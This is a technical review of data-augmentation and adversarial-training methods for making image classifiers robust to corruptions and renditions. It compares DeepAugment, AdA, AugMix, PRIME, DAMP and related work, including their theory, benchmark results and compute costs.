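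The ranking changes on corruptions, but less decisively than the averages suggest. Standard adversarial training had an error of 17.42% on CIFAR-10-C with an $\ell_2$ bound of 0.5 and 23.64% with an $\ell_\infty$ bound of 8/255, compared with 15.47% for AdA with EDSR. AdA's lead over the $\ell_2$ classifier comes from fog and contrast, where the $\ell_2$ classifier misclassified 33.9% and 44.8% of the pictures and AdA misclassified 11.8% and 14.9%. Averaged over the other 13 corruptions, the $\ell_2$ classifier did better, with an error of 14.0% against 15.8%.

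Calian and colleagues also cite an adversarially trained classifier from 2020 that scored 12.32% on CIFAR-10-C using extra training data. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2022), in *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions*, developed a form of perceptual adversarial training that needs less computation, and found that its gains add to those of AugMix and DeepAugment. Calian and colleagues report that the best classifier from Kireev and colleagues scored 11.47% with a smaller network than AdA's. This shows that adversarial training can improve robustness to corruptions without searching over the weights of an image-to-image network. But the score may include the benefit of AugMix, so it does not show that Kireev and colleagues' search beats AdA's.

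The paper's text and table conflict on the ImageNet results. The text says that AugMix and DeepAugment alone give almost no resistance to $\ell_2$ attacks on either dataset. In the ImageNet table, their accuracies are 12.8% and 17.8% under the weaker $\ell_2$ attack, and the near-zero figures, 0.2% and 0.4%, are listed under $\ell_\infty$.

The table's headings are probably right. A 224-pixel colour picture has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Changing every value by 1/255 gives an $\ell_2$ length of

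$$\frac{\sqrt{150{,}528}}{255} \approx 1.52$$

which is three times the $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5, so the $\ell_\infty$ attack has more room to do damage. A CIFAR-10 picture has only 3,072 values, and the same change has a length of 0.22, well inside the $\ell_2$ limit. One would therefore expect the $\ell_2$ attack to be harsher on CIFAR-10 and the $\ell_\infty$ attack to be harsher on ImageNet, as the tables show. The sentence in the text seems to describe only CIFAR-10.

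Taking the headings as printed, the classifier with standard training had 14.8% accuracy under the $\ell_2$ attack and 0.25% under the $\ell_\infty$ attack. AdA with EDSR and AugMix had 33.3% and 7.4%. Adding CAE and DeepAugment raised these to 36.6% and 12.1%, although the combination was less accurate on clean photographs. Calian and colleagues trained adversarial baselines only on CIFAR-10, so there is no direct comparison with standard adversarial training on ImageNet.

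### Replication and later use

AdA appears to have no independent replication and no public code. In the abstract of the conference version, Calian and colleagues claim a record on CIFAR-10-C and better resistance to pixel attacks on both datasets, and their own tables support both claims. An independent check is more desirable because the CIFAR-10 classifiers differ between the paper's two versions, with the standard one's error on corrupted pictures going from 25.17% to 29.37%.

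DeepAugment has a better record. In *PRIME* (2021), Modas, Rade and colleagues used it to train a ResNet-18 on 100 ImageNet classes. Accuracy rose from 49.7% to 67.7% on corrupted pictures and fell from 88.0% to 86.3% on clean ones. This confirms the large gain on corruptions with a different network and a smaller dataset.

They discuss AdA but did not run it. They consider such methods too complex to be practical for large-scale tasks. They also say that neither DeepAugment nor AdA can work on CIFAR-100, because the pretrained networks are unavailable. That objection is hard to accept, because Calian and colleagues used the same EDSR weights for both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and CIFAR-100 pictures are the same size as those in CIFAR-10. Anyone could also train new distortion networks on CIFAR-100, as Calian and colleagues did for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

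PRIME challenges the case for a search. It distorts pictures with random filters, warps and colour changes, then blends the results, without using an image-to-image network or the classifier's loss. On full-size ImageNet pictures it scored 57.5, compared with 60.4 for DeepAugment, and the two together scored 51.3. On CIFAR-10-C, PRIME with a consistency penalty scored 10.2% with a ResNet-18, while AdA alone scored 15.47% with the larger ResNet-50. The training set-ups differ, so these scores don't show which method is better, but random distortions can evidently reach this level of robustness if they are varied enough.

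## Why the distortions transfer to some shifts and not others

DeepAugment helps much more with noise than with zoom blur, and it helps with cartoons but not with French storefronts. The main explanation for corruptions is coverage, the idea that training works if its distortions include those in the images the classifier is later used on. Coverage explains much of the pattern on corrupted photographs, but it explains renditions less well, because a perturbed network does not turn a photograph of a dog into an embroidery of one.

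### The coverage condition

Calian and colleagues state the condition for a simplified problem with two classes and a perfect labelling rule, $f^*$. Each setting $\phi$ of the distortion network's weights defines one distortion, $c_\phi$. An unknown distribution $\alpha$ describes how often each distortion occurs in use, while training draws its distortions from a known distribution $\beta$. Coverage then has two parts:

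- Any group of distortions that can occur in use can also occur in training: if $\alpha(W) > 0$, then $\beta(W) > 0$.
- No training distortion changes the correct label: $f^*(c_\phi(x)) = f^*(x)$.

Under these conditions, minimising the training loss is consistent, meaning that the expected error on the distortions seen at test time falls to zero as the training set grows. The perfect rule makes no mistakes on any training distortion, so with unlimited data only classifiers that make almost no mistakes can match its loss. A classifier that makes no mistakes on anything $\beta$ produces also makes none on what $\alpha$ produces. This assumes that the classifier's architecture can represent the perfect rule and that training finds the minimum.

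Coverage doesn't require each distortion to be equally common in the two distributions. If fog makes up one in 10,000 training distortions but one in ten pictures in use, coverage still holds, but a distorted copy of ImageNet would contain only about 128 foggy pictures. The theorem does not establish whether that is enough. Calian and colleagues note that DeepAugment's effectiveness depends on the ratio $\alpha(W)/\beta(W)$, which is 1,000 in this example.

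### Average and worst case

DeepAugment minimises the average loss over the training distortions, while AdA minimises the worst loss any of them can cause. Suppose a classifier handles every common distortion perfectly but misclassifies 60% of pictures with a rare one that makes up 1% of the training distortions. Its average training error is 0.6%, so DeepAugment has little error left to reduce. If half the pictures in use have the rare distortion, the classifier's error rises to 30%. If AdA's search were perfect, it would find the 60% error rate during training, and no mixture of these distortions could produce a higher one.

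AdA's ideal version therefore minimises an upper bound on the classifier's error in use. DeepAugment minimises a substitute for that error, although both objectives have the same perfect solution. In practice, AdA searches only briefly and may miss the worst distortion, so the bound may not hold.

In the theory, both methods also use the same set of distortions, but in practice AdA's small radius $\nu$ allows much milder changes than DeepAugment's operations. AdA's worse corruption scores when used alone therefore don't contradict the theory.

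### When coverage is incomplete

Exact coverage is unrealistic even for simple noise. Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so a very unlikely draw could turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog. Some pictures are also so close to the boundary between two classes that a tiny change alters the correct label. Calian and colleagues allow for both problems and show that, with unlimited data and a perfect search, AdA's error in use is at most

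$$\big(\gamma + 1 - \alpha(\Phi_1)\big)\,L_{\max}$$

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\gamma$ | The largest share of pictures that may be too close to a class boundary for the guarantee to apply |
| $\Phi_1$ | The distortions that training covers and that leave the labels of all the other pictures unchanged |
| $\alpha(\Phi_1)$ | The probability that a distortion met in use belongs to $\Phi_1$ |
| $L_{\max}$ | The largest possible loss, which is 1 when the loss simply counts mistakes |

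If $\gamma = 0.02$ and $\alpha(\Phi_1) = 0.90$, the bound is 0.02 + 1 − 0.90 = 0.12, so the classifier gets at most 12% of the pictures wrong. This calculation counts every picture near a boundary and every distortion outside $\Phi_1$ as an error, although a real classifier will get some of these right.

The two terms trade off. Setting aside more borderline pictures raises $\gamma$, but $\Phi_1$ can grow because more distortions leave the remaining labels unchanged. If raising $\gamma$ to 0.05 increased $\alpha(\Phi_1)$ to 0.95, the bound would fall to 0.10.

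Nobody can calculate this bound for a classifier facing unknown conditions, because $\alpha$ is unknown, but it does show how quickly the guarantee weakens. If training covers 40% of the distortions that occur in use, the bound is at least 0.60, and if it covers none, the bound is at least 1, which guarantees nothing.

### Whether the networks can produce the test corruptions

Calian and colleagues tested how well coverage holds by trying to reproduce the CIFAR-10-C corruptions with EDSR and CAE. For each of 640 pairs of clean and corrupted pictures, they adjusted the network's weights for 50 steps to make its output from the clean picture as similar as possible to the corrupted one. They measured similarity with SSIM and added a small penalty for large weight changes.

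The average SSIM was 0.91 for EDSR and 0.84 for CAE. Both networks approximated most corruptions well but did poorly on brightness and snow. EDSR was better on most corruptions, and CAE was better on a few, including fog, frost and snow.

This shows that suitable weights exist for most of the corruptions, but not that either augmentation finds them. DeepAugment would have to reach similar weights through its random operations, and AdA would have to reach them within its radius. The reconstruction had much more freedom to change the weights. Its optimiser, Adam, moves each weight by up to roughly the learning rate at each step, so 50 steps at a learning rate of 0.001 could move a weight by about 0.05. If all 36,864 weights of a typical EDSR layer moved that far, the change would have a norm of 9.6. To keep that change within AdA's usual 1.5% limit, the layer's weights would need a norm of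 at least 640, or a typical size above 3. Weights in such layers are normally well below 1.

Fitting each pair separately also makes the task easier. EDSR has about 446 parameters for every colour value in a CIFAR-10 picture, so the fitted weights may reproduce the noise in one picture without adding similar noise to another. The coverage theory requires a distortion that works across pictures. Applying each set of fitted weights to new pictures would test whether the weights produce one.

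The reconstruction scores also predict training results poorly. CAE reproduced fog, frost and snow better than EDSR, yet AdA produced a CIFAR-10 classifier that was much worse on weather corruptions with CAE than with EDSR, probably because CAE blurs small pictures. On ImageNet, DeepAugment helped almost as much with snow as with frost, although neither network could reproduce snow well.

### What AugMix covers and DeepAugment misses

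AugMix is a useful comparison because its handcrafted operations include translations, rotations and shears, which EDSR and CAE rarely produce. The table gives ImageNet-C corruption errors from Hendrycks and colleagues, divided by AlexNet's errors as usual.

| Corruption | Standard | AugMix | DeepAugment | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 80 | 67 | 49 | 46 |
| Impulse noise | 83 | 68 | 47 | 44 |
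| Pixelation | 77 | 60 | 48 | 43 |
| Frost | 75 | 68 | 60 | 57 |
| Motion blur | 78 | 59 | 65 | 50 |
| Zoom blur | 80 | 64 | 76 | 61 |
| Contrast | 71 | 57 | 61 | 48 |
| Elastic stretching | 85 | 74 | 76 | 71 |

DeepAugment did better than AugMix on 10 of the 15 corruptions, with its largest leads on noise and pixelation. Both damage fine detail, which AugMix's operations mostly move or recolour. A perturbed image-to-image network processes fine detail through many layers, so it can damage that detail in many ways.

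AugMix did better on motion blur and much better on zoom blur, even though it contains no blur operation. Its advantage probably comes from blending shifted copies of the picture. If a row of pixels has the values 10, 10, 50, 50, a copy shifted one pixel to the right is 10, 10, 10, 50. Averaging the two gives 10, 10, 30, 50, which has a softer edge, as if the camera had moved.

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, tested this explanation on CIFAR-10. They trained separate classifiers, each with one kind of operation, and tested them on motion blur. As in AugMix, the training images were blends of several altered copies. Shifts, shears and rotations reduced the error substantially, while colour operations did not help. So excluding the test corruptions by name, as the AugMix developers did, does not keep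 similar distortions out of the training set.

The combination of AugMix and DeepAugment had the lowest error on 14 of the 15 corruptions. The exception was brightness, where its error was one point higher than that of DeepAugment alone. This fits the coverage explanation if each method supplied distortions that the other lacked.

### Measuring similarity to the test corruptions

Mintun and colleagues turned the idea of similarity into a number. They begin with a classifier that has had only standard augmentation and use the activations in its last hidden layer as features. For an image change $t$, such as a rotation or a particular blur, they calculate how far it moves these features on average:

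$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\hat f(t(x)) - \hat f(x)\big]$$

Here $\hat f(x)$ is the list of features for picture $x$. The minimal sample distance between an augmentation and a corruption is then

$$d_{\text{MSD}} = \min_{a \in A}\;\big\|f(a) - \mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)]\big\|$$

where $A$ is a large sample of changes drawn from the augmentation and the second term is the corruption's average effect. Suppose there are only two features and the corruption moves them by (3, 4) on average. Three sampled augmentations move them by (0, 0), (3, 3) and (10, 0), which are 5, 1 and about 8.1 units away from the corruption. The minimal sample distance is 1. The average of the three augmentations is 3.3 units away, so comparing averages would hide the fact that one of them is very similar to the corruption.

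The minimum makes sense if a classifier can learn from rare examples. Mintun and colleagues trained classifiers on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur, and the error on impulse noise stayed low until the mixture contained almost no noise. Replacing AugMix's roughly five million distortions with a fixed set of 1,000 drawn at random left the error on CIFAR-10-C about the same. Using only the distortions most similar to the test improved accuracy by about one point, while the least similar ones lowered it by about five. At least on CIFAR-10, including a useful distortion matters more than repeating it, as the coverage condition suggests.

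They then trained classifiers with all 512 subsets of nine handcrafted operations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, where 1 would mean that error always rose with distance. The *Supplemental Material* gives correlations of 0.90 for impulse noise and 0.86 for motion blur, but only 0.35 for pixelation, 0.33 for JPEG compression and 0.27 for brightness.

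Pixelation is one of DeepAugment's greatest successes on ImageNet-C, so the weak correlation there leaves part of its performance unexplained. The correlation may be weak because the handcrafted operations were all too unlike pixelation for the distance to vary usefully. Calculating the distance between DeepAugment and each corruption would be a more direct test, but Mintun and colleagues did not do this.

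### DeepAugment on dissimilar corruptions

If augmentations help because they resemble the test corruptions, they should help less on corruptions chosen to be different. Mintun and colleagues created 30 new corruptions and kept the ten whose effects on the features were least like those of the corruptions in ImageNet-C. They set the severities of the resulting test, ImageNet-$\bar{\text{C}}$, so that it would be about as hard as ImageNet-C for a classifier trained with standard augmentation. They fixed this procedure before looking at results for any specialized augmentation.

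The next table gives plain error rates for ResNet-50 classifiers. Patch Gaussian adds noise to square areas of the picture.

| Training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-$\bar{\text{C}}$ | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-$\bar{\text{C}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| Repainting in artistic styles | 52.4% | 55.8% | 5.7 | 1.9 |
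| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

On the new corruptions, DeepAugment kept 58% of its gain, much more than Patch Gaussian did, and still had the lowest error of any single augmentation. The comparison is not fully controlled, because Mintun and colleagues used the released DeepAugment classifiers but trained most of the others themselves. They also tested five models that don't rely mainly on augmentation, including a vision transformer. Three did better on the new corruptions and two did slightly worse, so the new test does not seem to be harder in general.

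The results for individual corruptions are less encouraging than the average.

| New corruption | Standard | DeepAugment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-frequency noise | 79.0% | 50.9% | −28.1 |
| Blue-noise sample | 68.6% | 41.7% | −26.9 |
| Concentric sine waves | 84.7% | 74.6% | −10.1 |
| Perlin noise | 34.3% | 30.3% | −4.0 |
| Caustic refraction | 42.8% | 40.9% | −1.9 |
| Sparkles and inverse sparkles, average | 54.6% | 53.8% | −0.8 |
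| Brown noise | 37.5% | 37.2% | −0.3 |
| Plasma noise | 71.7% | 73.3% | +1.6 |
| Checkerboard | 49.4% | 53.9% | +4.5 |

The table averages the two sparkle corruptions because the paper and its supplement swap their labels.

The first three corruptions account for almost all of the gain. On the other seven, the average error was 49.3% with standard training and 49.0% with DeepAugment. Mintun and colleagues describe the blue-noise sample as conceptually similar to impulse noise, and suggest that their distance measure may not have captured this similarity. Blue noise, which produced one of DeepAugment's two largest gains, may therefore not belong in a test of dissimilar corruptions.

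The spatial scale of a distortion may matter more than whether it counts as noise. Blue noise consists mostly of fine detail, and Mintun and colleagues also treat the two wave patterns as relatively fine. Brown and plasma noise cover the picture with broad, cloudy variations, and DeepAugment hardly affected the error on either. The checkerboard hides parts of the object, which perturbing a network's filters is unlikely to do. Mintun and colleagues suggest that AutoAugment, a set of handcrafted operations, did well on the checkerboard because shifting and rotating a picture leaves parts of it empty.

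Damage to fine detail leaves much room for improvement because ordinary classifiers handle it badly, as an earlier experiment in the AugMix paper shows. Hendrycks and colleagues added 1,024 wave patterns, one at a time, to the CIFAR-10 test pictures. An ordinary classifier stayed accurate when the waves were broad, but its error rate exceeded 80% on fine ones. AugMix made the classifier much more robust to medium and fine waves.

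### Renditions and texture

DeepAugment also reduces the error on renditions, which its coverage of corruptions cannot fully explain. The usual explanation is texture bias, the idea that ordinary classifiers recognise objects mainly by their surface patterns. A cartoon cat has no fur, so a classifier that relies on fur fails to recognise it. DeepAugment distorts texture and leaves outlines mostly intact, which should encourage the classifier to use shape. Hendrycks and colleagues say their ImageNet-R results support this idea, but that it cannot be the full explanation because the results on geographic changes were poor.

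Evidence for texture bias comes largely from pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a bear with the surface of a clock. Ordinary classifiers usually name the texture, whereas people usually name the shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object that the texture in these pictures often covers both the object and the background, and includes pieces of contour. The researchers instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much of its original accuracy each classifier kept.

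| Information removed | Standard ResNet-50 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Texture, by smoothing | 80% | – |
| Overall shape, by shuffling a 3 × 3 grid of patches | 83% | – |
| Local shape, by shuffling a 6 × 6 grid of patches | 28% | 76% |

By this measure, the classifier depends most on local shape (the contours of an object's parts). A ResNet-50 with a more modern training recipe kept 62% of its accuracy without local shape, so a change in training alone can reduce this dependence. The 80% figure probably understates reliance on texture, because the smoothing filter left about half of the texture in place by Burgert and colleagues' own measurements. Most of the 800 test pictures were also ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence. Even so, texture bias is not a settled explanation for DeepAugment's success.

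*Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) provides more direct evidence by comparing 48 ResNet-50 classifiers that differed only in their training, including one trained with DeepAugment and AugMix. One test removed fine detail from the pictures by keeping only the lowest 10% to 40% of spatial frequencies. The classifier trained with both augmentations performed best overall on these pictures, which fits the idea that it relies less on fine texture.

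The same classifier could also recognise some pictures containing only fine detail, which most of the other classifiers got wrong and people probably could not recognise. It had therefore not simply switched from texture to shape. Varied distortions may instead teach a classifier to use several kinds of information, so that it can rely on the others when one is missing. Gavrikov and Keuper warn that success on fine detail could also come from shortcuts in the dataset, such as a frequency pattern common in one class.

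Shape bias is the share of decisions that follow shape when either shape or texture would count as correct. People score 0.96 and the ordinary ResNet-50 scores 0.21. Among classifiers that were not adversarially trained, those with a stronger shape bias tended to do better on renditions, sketches and stylised pictures, but not on corrupted photographs. Texture bias may therefore help explain the improvement on renditions, but it explains little about results on noise or blur. All of this evidence is correlational, and the classifier in the frequency test was trained with both augmentations, so the evidence does not isolate DeepAugment's effect.

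### Changes that local filters cannot make

EDSR and CAE consist mainly of convolutions, which use the same weights everywhere in the picture. For a row of pixels, the output at position $i$ is

$$y_i = \sum_k w_k\,x_{i+k}$$

where $k$ is the distance from position $i$ and $w_k$ is the weight for that distance. This formula can even shift the whole picture slightly, if the only weight that isn't zero is away from the centre.

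Changing an object's size means moving each pixel by an amount that depends on its position. Doubling a picture's width around its centre moves a pixel 10 places from the centre to position 20, and one 50 places away to position 100. In the formula $y_i = x_{i/2}$, with $i$ measured from the centre, the distance between input and output depends on $i$. A convolution uses the same distances at every position, so it cannot resize an object. Stacking layers widens the area that each output pixel depends on, but every position still gets the same treatment, apart from effects near the borders.

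This helps explain DeepAugment's weak result on zoom blur, which averages copies of a picture at different magnifications and so smears pixels near the edge much further than those near the centre. It also fits the results on clothing photographs, where DeepAugment did slightly worse on small garments than standard training did.

A change of viewpoint is harder still, because it reveals surfaces that the original photograph doesn't show. No filter can recover the front of a coat from a photograph of its back. A network could invent a plausible front only if it had learned what coats look like, but EDSR learned only to enlarge images, and CAE only to reconstruct them. The handcrafted rotations and shears in AugMix move pixels but don't add the missing surfaces either.

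A geographic shift changes what is in the picture. Perturbing a filter in the image-to-image network changes how a Canadian bakery looks but doesn't give it French architecture. More random perturbations of the same network wouldn't help, because it can't produce that kind of change.

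## What it costs and when another method is the better choice

DeepAugment does its extra work once, before training, while Noise2Net and AdA do theirs at every training step. None of them slows down the finished classifier, which runs without the distortion network. Between them, the methods take up extra disk space, training time and memory, and some set-ups lower accuracy on ordinary pictures.

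### Disk space and preparation for DeepAugment

DeepAugment runs each ImageNet photograph once through EDSR and once through CAE, for a total of 2 × 1,281,167 = 2,562,334 forward passes. A forward pass computes a network's output for a picture. Training also needs a backward pass, which calculates how each weight affected the loss and takes about twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass.

EDSR has few weights but applies most of them at every pixel, so it needs about 69 billion multiplications for a 224-pixel picture, compared with about 4 billion for ResNet-50. Running EDSR once over ImageNet still adds only about 6% to the arithmetic of a 90-epoch ResNet-50 training run. It may add more than 6% to the running time, because DeepAugment processes the pictures one at a time.

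The stored copies take up a lot of space. The 31.0-gigabyte archive *ImageNet_CAE_preprocessed_part2* holds only part of the CAE copy, and the EDSR copy must be stored as well. The total depends on the size and compression of the pictures. The two copies would take 64 gigabytes at 25 kilobytes per picture and 256 gigabytes at 100 kilobytes.

Training on the copies does not have to take longer than ordinary training. The combined set is three times as large, but a user can keep the number of updates fixed, so the classifier sees each picture less often.

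### Work during training

Noise2Net needs no stored copies, but it distorts every picture again in every epoch. Over 90 epochs of ImageNet, this takes about 115 million forward passes, 45 times as many as DeepAugment makes. Noise2Net has only four blocks and needs no backward passes, so distorting a picture takes far less computation than one step of AdA's search.

With $M$ search steps, AdA makes $M$ forward and backward passes through both the classifier and the distortion network. It then makes one more forward pass through the distortion network to produce the final picture, and one forward and backward pass through the classifier to update it. The table compares methods using the analysis of compute by Calian and colleagues, and counts a forward and backward pass through the classifier as one classifier pass.

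| Method | Classifier passes per picture | Passes through a second network |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 1 | None |
| DeepAugment | 1 | 1 forward per network, before training |
| Pixel-level adversarial training, 10 steps | 11 | None |
| AdA, 3 steps (ImageNet) | 4 | 3 forward and backward, 1 forward |
| AdA, 10 steps (CIFAR-10) | 11 | 10 forward and backward, 1 forward |
| Perceptual adversarial training, 10 steps | Up to 51 | Up to 50 forward and backward, 11 forward |

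Counting only classifier passes understates the computation AdA needs. At 128 pixels, EDSR needs about 22 billion multiplications per forward pass and ResNet-50 about 1.3 billion. Counting both networks, a three-step AdA update with EDSR takes roughly 60 times as much arithmetic as an ordinary update. Halving the picture's width and height before EDSR doubles them again reduces this to about 18 times.

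U-Net is a much smaller distortion network than EDSR, but it helps less. On CIFAR-10-C, AdA had an error of 23.11% with U-Net and 15.47% with EDSR. On ImageNet-C, AdA with U-Net alone had an mCE of 83.51, slightly worse than the 82.40 for standard training. Using fewer search steps is a better way to reduce compute on CIFAR-10, where four steps were enough. Four steps take five classifier passes instead of eleven.

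For someone who already uses DeepAugment and AugMix, this is a lot of extra computation on small pictures, where adding AdA lowered the error by only 0.16 points.

### Why AdA processes pictures in tiny groups

AdA also needs more memory than a search over pixels, because every picture has its own set of changes to the distortion network's weights. One set for EDSR takes 5.48 megabytes. A batch of 4,096 pictures, the size that Calian and colleagues used on ImageNet, would need

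$$4{,}096 \times 5.48\ \text{MB} \approx 22\ \text{GB}$$

for the weight changes alone. With CAE it would need about 37 gigabytes.

To limit memory use, the program divides the batch into "nano-batches" and searches for distortions one nano-batch at a time. Each processor handles eight pictures at once for CIFAR-10 and only one for ImageNet. The weight changes then take 44 megabytes per processor for CIFAR-10 and 5.48 megabytes for ImageNet. Searching in small groups slows training. If 32 processors share a batch of 4,096 ImageNet pictures, each has to run 128 searches one after another before the classifier can update once.

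Stored activations probably take up more memory than the weight changes. The backward pass uses the activations from the forward pass, so they have to be kept until then. Each of EDSR's 64-channel layers produces about 4 megabytes of activations for a 128-pixel picture. Over more than 30 layers, this comes to about 140 megabytes per picture, some 25 times the size of the weight changes.

Shrinking the pictures reduces the activations and the arithmetic. A picture 224 pixels on a side has about three times as many pixels as one 128 pixels on a side, the size Calian and colleagues chose. Shrinking does not reduce the size of the weight changes, which depends only on the distortion network.

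### Accuracy on ordinary pictures

DeepAugment can also lower accuracy on undamaged pictures, by amounts that vary widely between studies. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) reports the following accuracies. TinyImageNet is a set of 64×64-pixel pictures from 200 of ImageNet's classes.

| Test | Standard | AugMix | DeepAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
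| ImageNet | 69.5% | 69.3% | 65.1% |
| TinyImageNet | 64.7% | 65.1% | 69.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.3% | 95.6% | 80.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 64.8% | 70.4% | 49.3% |

This table shows losses on ImageNet and CIFAR, including 9.3 points on CIFAR-10, but the founding papers reported gains. Hendrycks and colleagues found a gain of 0.6 points on ImageNet, and Calian and colleagues found a gain of 1.4 points on CIFAR-10. One likely cause of the CIFAR losses is that the distortion is too strong for 32-pixel pictures. On ImageNet, the low baseline suggests a smaller classifier, which may have less capacity to learn both distorted and clean pictures.

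Someone preparing DeepAugment copies for a new dataset can easily detect a ten-point drop in accuracy on clean pictures before a full training run by training a small classifier for a few epochs with and without the copies.

### Cheaper augmentations

AugMix needs no second network and makes each mixture with at most nine simple operations. Most of its extra computation comes from the consistency penalty, which requires the classifier to process three versions of each picture. Vaish, Wang and Strisciuglio (2024), in *Fourier-basis functions to bridge augmentation gap*, compared the computing resources used by several such methods with those used by standard training.

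| Method | Computation | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 1 | 1 |
| PRIME | 1 | 2.50 |
| Random waves (AFA) | 2 | 1.62 |
| AugMix with consistency penalty | 3 | 2.66 |
| AugMax, 5 search steps | 8 | 2.35 |

AugMax searches for the most harmful combination of AugMix's operations. Its factor of 8 equals five passes for the search plus three for the consistency penalty, so the computation column appears to count classifier passes but not the work of altering the pictures. By that count, AdA's factor would be 4 on ImageNet and 11 on CIFAR-10, excluding the computation for the distortion network.

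AFA (Auxiliary Fourier-basis Augmentation) chooses distortions at random instead of searching for them. It adds a striped wave pattern to each colour channel, with a random frequency, direction and strength, and strong waves are rare. The classifier trains on these pictures alongside pictures from another augmentation. It keeps separate batch-normalisation statistics for each group so that the unnatural pictures do not skew the statistics for the rest.

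Vaish and colleagues tested AFA and AugMax as additions to AugMix, and found that AFA, which uses random waves, did about as well as AugMax, which uses a search that needed four times the computation. On CIFAR-10-C, accuracy was 86.5% with AugMix alone, 90.4% with AugMax and 89.8% with AFA and no consistency penalty. On CIFAR-100-C the three figures were 61.6%, 65.8% and 66.7%. On ImageNet, AFA beat AugMax by 4.1 points on corrupted pictures and 1.6 points on clean ones.

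### Disturbing the classifier's own weights

*Improving robustness to corruptions with multiplicative weight perturbations* (Trinh, Heinonen and colleagues, 2024) introduces DAMP, a method that perturbs the classifier's weights instead of the pictures. During training, DAMP multiplies each weight by a random number close to 1.

The idea comes from a property of a single artificial neuron. Suppose a weight of 2 multiplies a pixel value of 10, giving 20. If a corruption raises the pixel to 12, the product becomes 24. Raising the weight by 20%, to 2.4, has the same effect on the original pixel. In general, for an input $x$, a change $\epsilon$ and weights $w$,

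$$w^\top(x+\epsilon) = \big(w\circ(1+\epsilon/x)\big)^\top x$$

where $\circ$ multiplies matching entries. The formula fails where $x$ is zero, so no change of weight can imitate noise on a completely black pixel. The right multiplier also depends on the picture and the corruption, while DAMP draws its multipliers at random.

The method therefore assumes, as Trinh and colleagues acknowledge, that resistance to easily simulated disturbances carries over to real corruptions. This assumption can fail. In experiments by Geirhos and colleagues, training on one kind of noise did not help with another. Trinh and colleagues, however, report better results on corrupted pictures across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and ImageNet, without a loss on clean ones.

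DAMP takes about as long as ordinary training. It splits each batch into smaller groups and draws one set of random weight multipliers per group, so the classifier still processes each picture once. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which searches for a harmful change to the weights instead of drawing one at random, takes twice as long per step. DAMP also trained ViT-S/16 from scratch on ImageNet to a clean error of 23.7% with only basic augmentation. ViT-S/16 is a small vision transformer, a network that splits a picture into patches and learns which patches to relate to each other. Vision transformers usually need heavy augmentation to reach that error.

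### Small pictures and the leaderboard

The best recent results on CIFAR come from methods that do not use DeepAugment. In *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) start with a million pictures from an image generator. They repaint some of these and some of the real photographs in the styles of 1,000 paintings. They also apply TrivialAugment, which picks one standard operation at random. The repainting hides unrealistic textures in the generated pictures but keeps the shapes.

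The table gives accuracy on corrupted pictures after 300 epochs. The fourth and sixth rows use noise that is closely related to the types in the tests but does not include those exact types. NoisyMix combines AugMix with noise and with blends of different training pictures.

| Training | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | TinyImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 71.6% | 48.1% | 24.7% |
| AugMix | 86.6% | 63.0% | 36.1% |
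| AugMix and DeepAugment | 88.7% | 63.4% | 36.3% |
| TrivialAugment, erased patches and noise | 91.7% | 71.2% | 40.3% |
| NoisyMix | 92.4% | 72.4% | 40.9% |
| Stylised synthetic data, erased patches and noise | 92.4% | 72.9% | 48.4% |

Although Siedel and colleagues enlarged the pictures before distorting them, adding DeepAugment to AugMix gained 2.2 points on CIFAR-10-C and almost nothing on the other two standard tests. It gained 4.1 points on TinyImageNet with the dissimilar corruptions that Mintun and colleagues designed. Simple operations with noise still beat the combination of AugMix and DeepAugment on all three standard tests, and they don't need stored copies or a second network.

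A classifier trained with the stylised synthetic data for 600 epochs reached 93.54% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C. As of December 2025, NoisyMix led the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 corruption rankings on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, with accuracies of 92.78% and 72.06%. Both methods beat AdA's former CIFAR-10-C record of 92.17% accuracy (7.83% error).

Stylised data slows training. On one graphics processor, an epoch of CIFAR-100 took 18 seconds with standard training, 38 with NoisyMix and 48 with stylisation. At that speed, 600 epochs take eight hours, not counting the time to train the image generator and produce a million pictures. The method also has several settings whose best values differ between datasets. Generated pictures without stylisation raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C only from 71.6% to 72.8%.

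### Better training, refined filters and larger networks

Changing the network itself can also make a classifier more robust. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Suppress and Diversify*, look for filters in the classifier whose outputs stay stable when the input picture is corrupted. Between epochs, their program keeps the more stable half of the filters and replaces the rest with copies of that half, altered by shuffling channels and then flipping or transposing the filters.

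| Classifier | mCE before | mCE after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 72.4 | 75.7% | 74.5% |
| ResNet-50, AugMix | 72.8 | 68.1 | 76.2% | 74.9% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 66.5 | 61.5 | 80.7% | 79.5% |
| ConvNeXt-base, modern training | 53.6 | 50.7 | 84.0% | 82.9% |

The refinement lowers the mCE by three to five points, but it also lowers clean accuracy by about one point. It adds no parameters and no work after training. DeepAugment lowers the mCE of ResNet-50 much more, by 16.3 points, but the refinement might also help when combined with DeepAugment, as it did with AugMix.

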